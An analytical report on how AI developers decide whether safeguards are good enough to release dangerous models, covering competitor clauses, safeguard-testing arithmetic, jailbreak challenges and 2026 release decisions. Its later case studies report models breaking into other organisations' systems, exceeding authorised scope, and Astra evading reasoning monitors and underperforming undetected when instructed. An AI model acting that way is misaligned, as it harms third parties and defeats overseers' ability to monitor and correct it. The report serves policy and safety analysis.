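Anthropic calls its reasoning "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But two companies can each make this argument about the other.

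Suppose companies A and B sell equally dangerous models, and every attacker can use either one. The annual chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both models are on sale, 2 percent if only one is, and zero if neither is. Writing *R* for the risk from the models on sale,

*R*(A, B) − *R*(B) = 0 and *R*(A, B) − *R*(A) = 0, but *R*(A, B) − *R*(none) = 2 percent.

If companies A and B both sell a risky model, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change nothing, yet together they cause the whole risk. The risk from B's model is unavoidable for A only if B would keep selling after A withdrew, and B may be selling because A still does.

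When models are not perfect substitutes, the risks they add accumulate. Suppose ten companies each release a model that creates an independent 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that allows any release adding less than 1 percentage point would permit all ten, for a total risk of 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9 percent. A limit of 1 percent on the total would have stopped the third release. That would be hard on the third company, whose model is no worse than the first two. Someone would also have to decide which companies may use up the allowance, and only a regulator or the companies acting by agreement could do that.

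Each release also gives the next company a better excuse, because that company can point to a rival's existing product. The first developer to cross a threshold can only argue that a rival's product is coming. OpenAI's third condition slows the decline in safeguards by requiring a company to stay more protective than its careless rival. But the least careful company still sets the standard, so a newcomer with no filters at all would lower it again.

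The argument is much stronger when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall those copies and the risk is unavoidable. If the model runs only on the rival's server, the rival might soon fix its filter or a regulator might suspend access.

The claim about influence supports continued research better than it supports a particular release. A developer that keeps a model from the public can still study it, offer it to vetted users and sell its older models. It could lose revenue and staff, and therefore some of its safety work, during a long delay, but probably not during a delay of a month or two. Less careful companies can make the same claim, since most developers believe the world is better off when they lead.

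### What a competitor clause does to the search for safeguards

Under the presumptive frameworks, a developer may release a model once it has shown that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, or *r*(*s*) ≤ *a*. Under a competitor clause, the developer instead needs to show only that the release adds little risk. That is, *R*₁ − *R*₀ must be small, where *R*₀ is the risk the world faces without the release and *R*₁ is the risk with it.

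A developer that passes the second test but fails the first can release the model without having found a sufficient mitigation and without declaring the risk unmitigable. It then matters little whether the developer has searched every safeguard, or any beyond those it already has. It has accepted an unmitigated risk because of what a competitor did. An honest developer would record this instead of listing its safeguards as sufficient.

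A developer that justifies a release by pointing to its competitors' models should have to produce good evidence about them. It can buy access to a competitor's public model and run the same attacks on it, but it can't see the competitor's account monitoring or how quickly its staff ban suspicious users. It also needs to show that the same attackers could reach the competitor's model and that the competitor is unlikely to fix the weakness in its safeguards soon. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could learn much about its competitors' safeguards, and gave this as a reason not to promise delays that depend on those safeguards. The same doubt is an equally good reason to distrust a claim that a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

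OpenAI's text does not name an outside body that must receive this evidence. The company must acknowledge the change and support its claim to be more protective, but it does not have to publish its proof that the rival's safeguards are worse or its estimate of the effect on overall risk. Anthropic's written policy requires more. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must approve going ahead if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role", but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether it does.

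Neither framework requires the developer to tell the rival or a regulator about the gap it found. Reporting the gap would take little effort and might remove the danger instead of adding a second model to it. A regulator could require such a report from any developer that cites a rival's release to justify its own.

### The biology model and a careless rival

A competitor has now put a similar biology model on general release. The developer's testers get a full answer from it using a single account, without splitting the question. The developer estimates that the rival's model creates a 2 percent annual chance of a catastrophe. Its own model, with the account-splitting gap, would create a 1.5 percent chance if it were the only one on sale. Most attackers would choose the easier model, so with both available the estimated total is 2.3 percent.

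With a limit of 1 percent, the presumptive rule prohibits general release, because 1.5 percent is too high. Under OpenAI's clause, the developer has a case for release because it has confirmed the rival's weakness, has stronger filters, and can announce that it is lowering its requirements. The decision depends on whether an extra 0.3 points "meaningfully" increases the risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as meaningful. The estimate is also uncertain, because an attacker might use one model's partial answer to check or complete the other's.

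Anthropic's delay clauses still would not apply, so its executives would make the decision. They would have to explain any reliance on the rival's model only if they also judged the industry-wide risk to be high.

If the rival closes its gap a month later, the developer's unchanged model goes from adding 0.3 points to adding nearly 1.5. Any approval that rests on a competitor's failure should therefore end when the competitor fixes it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall published weights, so the rival's general release is not a good reason to publish them. Access for vetted institutions met the 1 percent limit before the rival released anything, so the developer can offer it without mentioning competitors.

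## Whether a longer search leads to better release decisions

A reviewer who is about to refuse a release has to decide whether to test one more safeguard first, even if a competitor has released something similar. Another test might find one that works, but it also takes time and gives a bad safeguard another chance to pass by luck. Simple arithmetic shows when more testing improves or worsens the decision. The probabilities and values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model.

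### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose the developer of the biology model lists twenty candidate safeguards, including account linking and the stricter filter. Each can be on or off, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations with at least one switched on. Testing one combination a day would take about 2,870 years. An automated system that tested a thousand a day would still take nearly three years, and by then the model would be out of date.

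Most safeguards also have settings. If each of the twenty could be off or at one of three levels of strictness, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the automated system would need three million years to test them all. So no developer could comply with a rule that literally required testing every combination.

If adding a safeguard never weakens the others, the developer can switch on all twenty at once and have testers attack the system. If the testers get through, no smaller combination would have stopped them, so one test rules out all 1,048,575 combinations. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that parts which work correctly alone can create new weaknesses together, which is one reason developers test safeguards both singly and in combination. The single test also covers only the twenty safeguards on the list, not those nobody has thought of.

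### What repeated failure shows

Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50 percent chance that exactly one of the twenty works on its own, and a 50 percent chance that none does. Each candidate is equally likely to be the one that works, and the tests never make mistakes. After *k* failures, the chance that one of the remaining candidates works is

(20 − *k*) / (40 − *k*).

If a developer has a list of twenty possible mitigations and starts with even odds that exactly one of them works, each being equally likely, then after ten have failed the chance that one of the rest works is one third. After eighteen failures, it is still about 9 percent. Ten failures are therefore a good reason to refuse release for now and record the risk as unmitigated, but weak evidence that it is unmitigable. A reviewer who wanted to be 95 percent sure that nothing on the list works would have to test nineteen of the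 twenty.

Testing every safeguard on the list may not be enough, because the list may be incomplete. Suppose that before testing, the reviewer saw a 40 percent chance that a listed safeguard works, a 10 percent chance that only an unlisted one does, and a 50 percent chance that none does. After all twenty candidates fail, the chance that an unlisted safeguard works is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. To make that chance much lower, the reviewer needs an argument that also covers unlisted safeguards, such as the one about server-side filters and published weights.

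We learn more from failed mitigations when the candidates are similar. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in an early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the search closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent. But 98 percent of the automated proposals for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used the same published technique.

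The experiment studied a model's own behaviour rather than filters against misuse, but a list of twenty filters could have the same problem. If all twenty are versions of one idea that either works or doesn't, one reliable failure reduces the chance that the idea works from 50 percent to almost zero, and the other nineteen tests add very little. A reviewer learns more from tests of five different kinds of safeguard than from tests of twenty versions of one.

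### How a long search produces false passes

Real tests can be wrong, and the dangerous error is a false pass, when a safeguard that doesn't work passes because the testers miss its weakness. Suppose none of the twenty candidates works, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. To keep that chance to 5 percent, each test would need a false-pass rate of about 0.26 percent.

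A reviewer who managed to test all 1,048,575 combinations at the 5 percent rate could expect about 52,000 false passes. If the reviewer approved any combination that passed, the exhaustion rule would almost guarantee the release of a model with no working safeguard.

A single pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, where one of the twenty might work, the first candidate has a 2.5 percent chance of being the right one. If it passes a test with a 5 percent false-pass rate, the chance that it really works is

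0.025 / (0.025 + 0.975 × 0.05),

or about 34 percent. This assumes that a good safeguard always passes. Most passes at this stage would be false, because there are so many more bad candidates than good ones.

The easiest remedy is to have a second team retest only the safeguards that the first team passed, which adds little work. If each team has a 5 percent false-pass rate and their mistakes are independent, a bad safeguard has a 0.25 percent chance of passing both tests, just under the rate needed for twenty candidates. But if both teams use the same methods, they will probably miss the same weaknesses, and the second test will add much less.

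Developers can create the same problem even when they have no duty to search before refusal. Under the strict burden of proof, a developer might test twenty safeguards privately and submit only the one that passed. Under the draft rule set out earlier, it might apply twenty times. In either case, the reviewer needs to know how many safeguards the developer tried and how the others did, and should ask for stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows.

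### When another test is worth its cost

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives economists' standard answer to when to stop searching. In its model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each reward it might contain. She can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she finds.

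Weitzman proved that Pandora can give each box a score, called its reservation price, that depends only on that box. She opens the boxes in order from the highest score to the lowest, and stops when the best reward she has found is higher than the score of every box still closed.

If a box contains either a fixed reward *B* or nothing, its score is *B* − *c*/*q*, where *c* is the cost of opening it and *q* is the chance that it contains the reward. When Pandora has nothing to fall back on, the box is worth opening only if its score is above zero, or *q* > *c*/*B*. If a test costs 4 and a working safeguard is worth 100, the reviewer should test only candidates with more than a 4 percent chance of working. The cost includes any harm from delay, which was one of the objections to the nine-month search in *Golan*.

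If the reviewer can already approve something useful, the next safeguard needs a higher chance of success to be worth testing. Suppose general release would provide 100 units of benefit and access for vetted institutions would provide 80. A safeguard that makes general release possible would then add only 20 units, so a test that uses up 4 units is worth running only if the chance of success is above 20 percent.

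Under the rule, the best option to test first can also be one that will probably fail. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can investigate two new technologies. The first is cheaper and faster to develop, saves more on average and always saves something. The second has only a one-in-five chance of working but would save far more if it did. The company should still start with the second, because success would end the search. Similarly, a mitigation that will probably fail but would allow general release may be worth testing before one that would almost certainly bring a small improvement to vetted access.

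Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. But in the twenty-candidate example, each failure makes each remaining candidate slightly more likely to be the one that works. The reviewer still should not start the search, as the rule implies, because the first candidate has only a 2.5 percent chance of working and testing until one worked would cost 61 on average for an expected gain of 50. But if twelve have already failed, finishing the last eight is worth slightly more than stopping, even though the next candidate has less than a 4 percent chance of working.

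Others have changed Weitzman's assumptions. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for many searchers who learn as they go. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take a box without looking inside, which can change the best search order and when to stop. For an AI developer, taking an unopened box would mean relying on an untested safeguard. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks don't allow this for a model over their main thresholds, so Weitzman's assumption that a box must be opened before it is taken is closer to their rules.

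### Adding the harm from a false pass

Pandora sees exactly what is in a box when she opens it, but a safeguard test can be wrong. Let *f* be the chance that a bad safeguard passes and *H* the harm from releasing the model with it. If the developer releases the model after a single pass, the next test is worth

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*fH* − *c*.

Suppose a candidate mitigation has a 10 percent chance of working, success is worth 100, a false pass causes harm of 1,000, and the test costs 4. If 5 percent of ineffective mitigations pass, the test's expected value is 10 − 45 − 4 = −39. If only 0.1 percent pass, it is 10 − 0.9 − 4, or about +5. The table keeps the benefit, harm and cost per test fixed and varies the other assumptions.

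| Chance that the candidate works | False-pass rate of each test | Passes needed for release | Value of testing the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | One | +6 |
| 10% | 0.1% | One | About +5 |
| 10% | 5% | One | −39 |
| 10% | 5% | Two, from independent teams | About +3 |
| 40% | 5% | One | +6 |

The value is −39 because the developer acts on one pass, after which the safeguard has only about a 69 percent chance of working. With harm ten times the benefit, the earlier *B* / (*B* + *H*) formula requires about 91 percent. Extra information should not hurt someone who uses it well. A careful reviewer would see that 69 percent is too low and refuse, losing only the test's cost of 4. A second independent pass raises the chance to about 98 percent, which is enough.

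For a candidate with a 10 percent chance of working, one test breaks even at a false-pass rate of about 0.67 percent. Above that rate, each additional test of a similar candidate adds an expected loss. A reviewer with a limited budget may therefore do better to test three candidates thoroughly than twenty quickly. If the tests remain unreliable, the reviewer can still improve the odds by choosing candidates more carefully. At a 5 percent false-pass rate, a candidate needs at least a 36 percent chance of working to be worth testing.

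### How reliable the tests are

The best recent evidence comes from tests in which people or automated systems try to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. A successful method is called a jailbreak, and it is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests.

*Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. The safeguards had improved, though. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. A one-hour test might have passed a safeguard that failed in the third hour.

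The number of testers also matters. In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a trial version of its classifiers. HackerOne, which helped run the event, reported in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants took part in more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A smaller test might easily have missed the problem. If each winning team counts as one participant, a random panel of 20 of the 339 participants would have had about a 78 percent chance of including none of the four winners. Professional testers should do better than a random panel, but if a small team finds nothing, the developer still can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the team lacked the right person.

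Anthropic has since compared human testers with an automated system. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a test based on the bounties the company had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic gave the automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 question-classifier pairs. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

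*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, adds details from Anthropic's later post on the system, Anvil, which is built on Claude. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. A reviewer who counted only highly serious jailbreaks as failures would have passed the safeguards on the other seven questions. If that bounty was part of the comparison, the automated system found something worse than the testers did on most of those seven, so some of the passes were probably false.

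This is strong evidence that weeks of human testing can miss serious weaknesses, but it doesn't give a false-pass rate. The automated system may have missed weaknesses too, and a jailbreak worse than the best human one is not always bad enough to make a release unacceptable. Anthropic also designed the comparison and judged the result against a goal it had set. The finding is somewhat more credible because it revealed flaws in the company's own classifiers.

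In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI independently tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate what it would cost to defeat their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

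That is a good result against an amateur, but it shows little about a group with a million dollars. FAR.AI also looked for general methods, whereas Anthropic scored its findings question by question, so a safeguard could do well in one test and badly in the other. A reviewer should record how much time, money and skill went into a test along with its result, because "no jailbreak found" means little without that information.

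### Making each test more reliable

A test is more useful when the testers are at least as well equipped as the attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. A company's own staff know the system well but may share the company's blind spots, so outside teams can catch different mistakes. Using an outside team also makes a second pass more independent of the first.

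Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, about its work with the American and British government testing bodies, supports giving testers more access and more time. Government testers could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts, which helped them refine their attacks. Working with the same teams for a long period also uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. A reviewer with a limited budget might therefore do better to pay one good team for a month than four teams for a week each, and then have a different team test anything that passes.

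A reviewer also needs to check the system as the developer will deploy it, because of gaps like the unfiltered contractor chats The Next Web reported on.

Test results also go out of date. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers adapt. A test passed last year may no longer be good evidence, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

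Faster automated tests would help a limited search most. A seven-week bounty would not fit in the 30-day review in the earlier example, but a two-day automated test could assess fifteen candidates, one after another. The test's false-pass rate would still have to be low, because a faster test with the same error rate would only produce false passes sooner. For the biology model, the reviewer should therefore use the month to attack account linking several times, in the form the developer would deploy, before starting on the rest of the list.

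## What developers did in 2026 when safeguards fell short, and who decided

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made release decisions with tests as imperfect as these. Enough is public to reconstruct five of those decisions, at least in part. Each time, the company gave the model to fewer people, limited what it would do, or waited while it worked on better safeguards. Neither company appears to have publicly declared that no safeguard could work. Each company's own executives made the final decisions.

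### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to a timeline Amodei posted in October (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public, partly because the model was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In later testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a working attack) for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many organisations take weeks to install the fix for such a flaw.

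Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the model. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic did not let its classifiers block these partners' exchanges because the release was so limited. Anthropic relied on careful selection of users instead. The discussion also quotes a statement that the decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which leaves most such decisions to two executives. Withholding the model was therefore voluntary, and the same executives could have released it without breaking a rule.

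On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic reserved a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted users. It had therefore matched the safeguards to each deployment option and stopped looking for one set that would suit everyone.

If Anthropic had called the risk of general release unmitigable in April, its own engineers would have contradicted that finding within about two months, with the June release. FAR.AI's tests in July, in which Fable 5 withstood every attack, gave the new safeguards some independent support. But the safeguards had a downside for honest users. Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, and it changed course two days after the launch when people objected.

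Amodei wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The wait gave defenders a head start but could not keep this cyber ability rare for long. Constantin notes that by October, Anthropic thought a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

### GPT-6 Astra's 27 days

OpenAI left a fuller record of its decision on Astra because it published four posts during the work. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

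OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was at Critical without waiting for proof, as a presumptive rule requires. But the pause was narrower than the general halt that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) interpreted the framework as requiring at Critical, because OpenAI let work continue where it met the new controls. OpenAI could defend this by saying it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at that level.

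The confirmation came from three kinds of test, which OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in writing attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts then directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

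In the same post, OpenAI judged that the safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for Astra to be released. It had considered two routes to that harm, one of which was a malicious user. On a set of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some jailbreaks still worked, OpenAI added filters, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and limits on access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with defenders approved under a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow.

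The model might also attack something without any user asking it to. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and added decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. As a second layer, OpenAI deployed monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised.

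OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, acknowledges a weakness in the second layer. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on purpose without being caught. Good behaviour in the decoy test is also weaker evidence when a model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI said that these failures occurred mostly when testers had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

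OpenAI's speed is another reason for caution. When it announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, it was still running a new wave of red-teaming (staged attacks by testers). Two days later, it reported that new rounds were complete. Human testers had spent seven weeks on Anthropic's classifiers and still missed serious jailbreaks. OpenAI also used automated attackers, but outsiders cannot tell from these posts how much effort went into the last round.

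The way a model is used can also change soon after its approval. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card that reports the model's safety tests. A finding that safeguards are sufficient when people type requests does not automatically apply to always-on agents.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because its own researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour by the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

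Restricting access can keep out malicious users, but it helps less when the model itself exceeds its instructions, because a trustworthy hospital or bank can suffer the damage as easily as anyone else. Vetted users might watch the model more closely or run it in isolation, but the main remedy is to change the model. That may be why OpenAI shelved this model when it had restricted the other two. Neither report mentions a finding that no safeguard would have worked.

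OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, from its first day, 5 November. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical and offered it to select customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing. OpenAI planned to give all approved Daybreak Red customers access within weeks. On the same day, it opened an older and weaker model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to the whole tier.

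GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are paired much like Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both companies ended up selling a model with a dangerous ability to a few customers and a version with that ability blocked to everyone else. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes a test of remote attacks in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks and Astra refused them all, even in its Daybreak Blue version.

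Outside testing by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, led OpenAI to refine the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. In Dragos's mock power plant, the model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays. OpenAI also reported that the model avoided services outside its permitted scope in 99.93 percent of tests without a deployment prompt (the standing instructions that a customer's version would carry) and in all tests with one. The older model did so in 94.49 percent of tests without the prompt. The new model's failure rate of 0.07 percent is small, but it would mean about seven breaches in 10,000 such tasks without the prompt.

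### Anthropic's paused launches and its delayed training

On 30 November Amodei announced two separate delays in one essay, and some reports conflated them. Johnson's (2026) headline, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, suggests that Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks. Nolan (2026) also describes the six weeks as a release pause in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two delays.

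In the first delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. In this report's terms, the risks in both cases were unmitigated.

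Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, by six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment methods, and that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, to safety and security work, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

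A decision to delay pre-training is not a finding about release safeguards, because the model does not yet exist to be tested or deployed. Withholding a finished model from the public does not stop a thief from copying its weights or the model from misbehaving on the company's own computers. Delaying training can reduce those risks, but it does not change models already on sale.

OpenAI's summer pauses were mostly of this second kind. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face break-in specifically, though *Path to Astra* dates the two-week pause to after the break-in. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations' systems (Axios, *Anthropic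 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Under one of the resulting OpenAI rules, if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they "cannot conclusively determine" this in time, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to show that the model did anything wrong, or that a milder response would have failed. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

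### Whether the pattern holds

| Model | Risk the developer found | Deployment option chosen | Safeguards added or awaited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Skill at defeating cyber defences | Cyber-defence partners only; later, general release as Fable 5 and vetted access to Mythos 5 | Filters on cyber, biology and chemistry requests | February to June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical cyber ability; unauthorised actions | General release with advanced cyber functions restricted | Stronger refusals, misuse filters, monitoring of the model's actions | 27 days |
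| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unauthorised actions | None; rollout halted | Not reported | Open-ended |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Critical cyber ability | Select vetted customers | Vetting, monitoring, isolation | Wider vetted access planned within weeks |
| Unnamed models (Anthropic) | Misuse | General release paused | Better misuse classifiers | Open-ended |

The pattern holds in all five cases, though GPT-6.1 Astra fits it least well, since a shelved model may never come back. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This suggests that he would require something like a finding of unmitigability to end the work altogether, but much less to delay a particular model. The Seoul commitments, on the reading given earlier, distinguish the two decisions in the same way.

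A sixth case may not belong on the list, because nobody has to decide whether safeguards are good enough for a release that the company never proposes. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes "Model 2", a model stronger than Mythos 5 that employees used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi thought it might be too dangerous to release, or might be specialised for internal work.

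Five cases cannot establish much. Even if they were a random sample of all such decisions, finding no declaration of unmitigability among them would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with developers making one in up to 45 percent of cases (since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The sample is far from random, because it comes from two companies that chose what to disclose and mostly described their own conduct. A company that privately concluded that a model's risks could not be mitigated would have little reason to announce it, so such cases are the least likely to become public. The sample also includes no case in which executives heard that the safeguards were inadequate and released the model anyway.

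The cases show that two leading developers could hold back a model without first proving that no safeguard would work. In the Mythos and Astra cases, where the order of events is clearest, the restriction came before the search for better safeguards.

### Who judged the safeguards insufficient

OpenAI's posts on Astra attribute each conclusion to "we" without naming who reached it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews such decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require mitigations, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee has the broadest written power to block a release of any body at either company, and it can use that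 power without first finding that a risk is unmitigable.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can select board members, which gives it indirect influence over the two executives who decide. But *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes an older article saying that those directors still owe duties to the stockholders. Since 19 November, the stockholders have included the public.

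| Who | Role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews safeguards and recommends | None |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes |
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive reports | Under the policy, they must approve going ahead if the case rests largely on competitors' risks |
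| External reviewers and embedded evaluators | Test, inspect and report | None under either framework |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would give the group a veto rather than only an advisory role. It would also make the choice of members more important, and those same leaders currently appoint them. The institute also asked Anthropic to restore its weakened promise to pause.

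A reviewing body also needs staff who can investigate. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has broken up the group that did this work, and also gives the case for the change. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may catch problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to tell close colleagues that a model isn't ready. We can't yet tell which effect is stronger at OpenAI.

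The warning about GPT-6.1 Astra came from researchers who had no formal veto. Their success shows that employees can have a lot of influence when executives listen to them, but a rule would be needed for cases where executives don't listen.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and given them what Amodei calls "employee-like access". An outside tester usually receives a model for a few weeks and attacks it. An embedded evaluator can also see how the company trains and uses the model. They may notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters on contractor chats, or notice that staff have softened an awkward finding.

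This kind of access can produce findings a company might not have chosen to publicise. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the evaluators cannot stop a release, and the company decides whether to invite them back, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

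The American government likewise learned of the decision to delay Astra but did not take part in it. OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, a White House official told Axios (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### The rewards for releasing and for holding back

A developer earns money from a model only if it finds the safeguards adequate for some group of customers. Each month of delay also lets competitors catch up, and Amodei says Anthropic's strict biology filters have given rivals a selling point. These pressures encourage developers to judge their safeguards good enough, and in all five cases the people who made the final decision worked for the company or sat on its board.

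Restraint can also benefit a developer. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delays, which suggests that the announcement didn't frighten investors. The rise is weak evidence that they valued restraint, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and, as Nolan reports, rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

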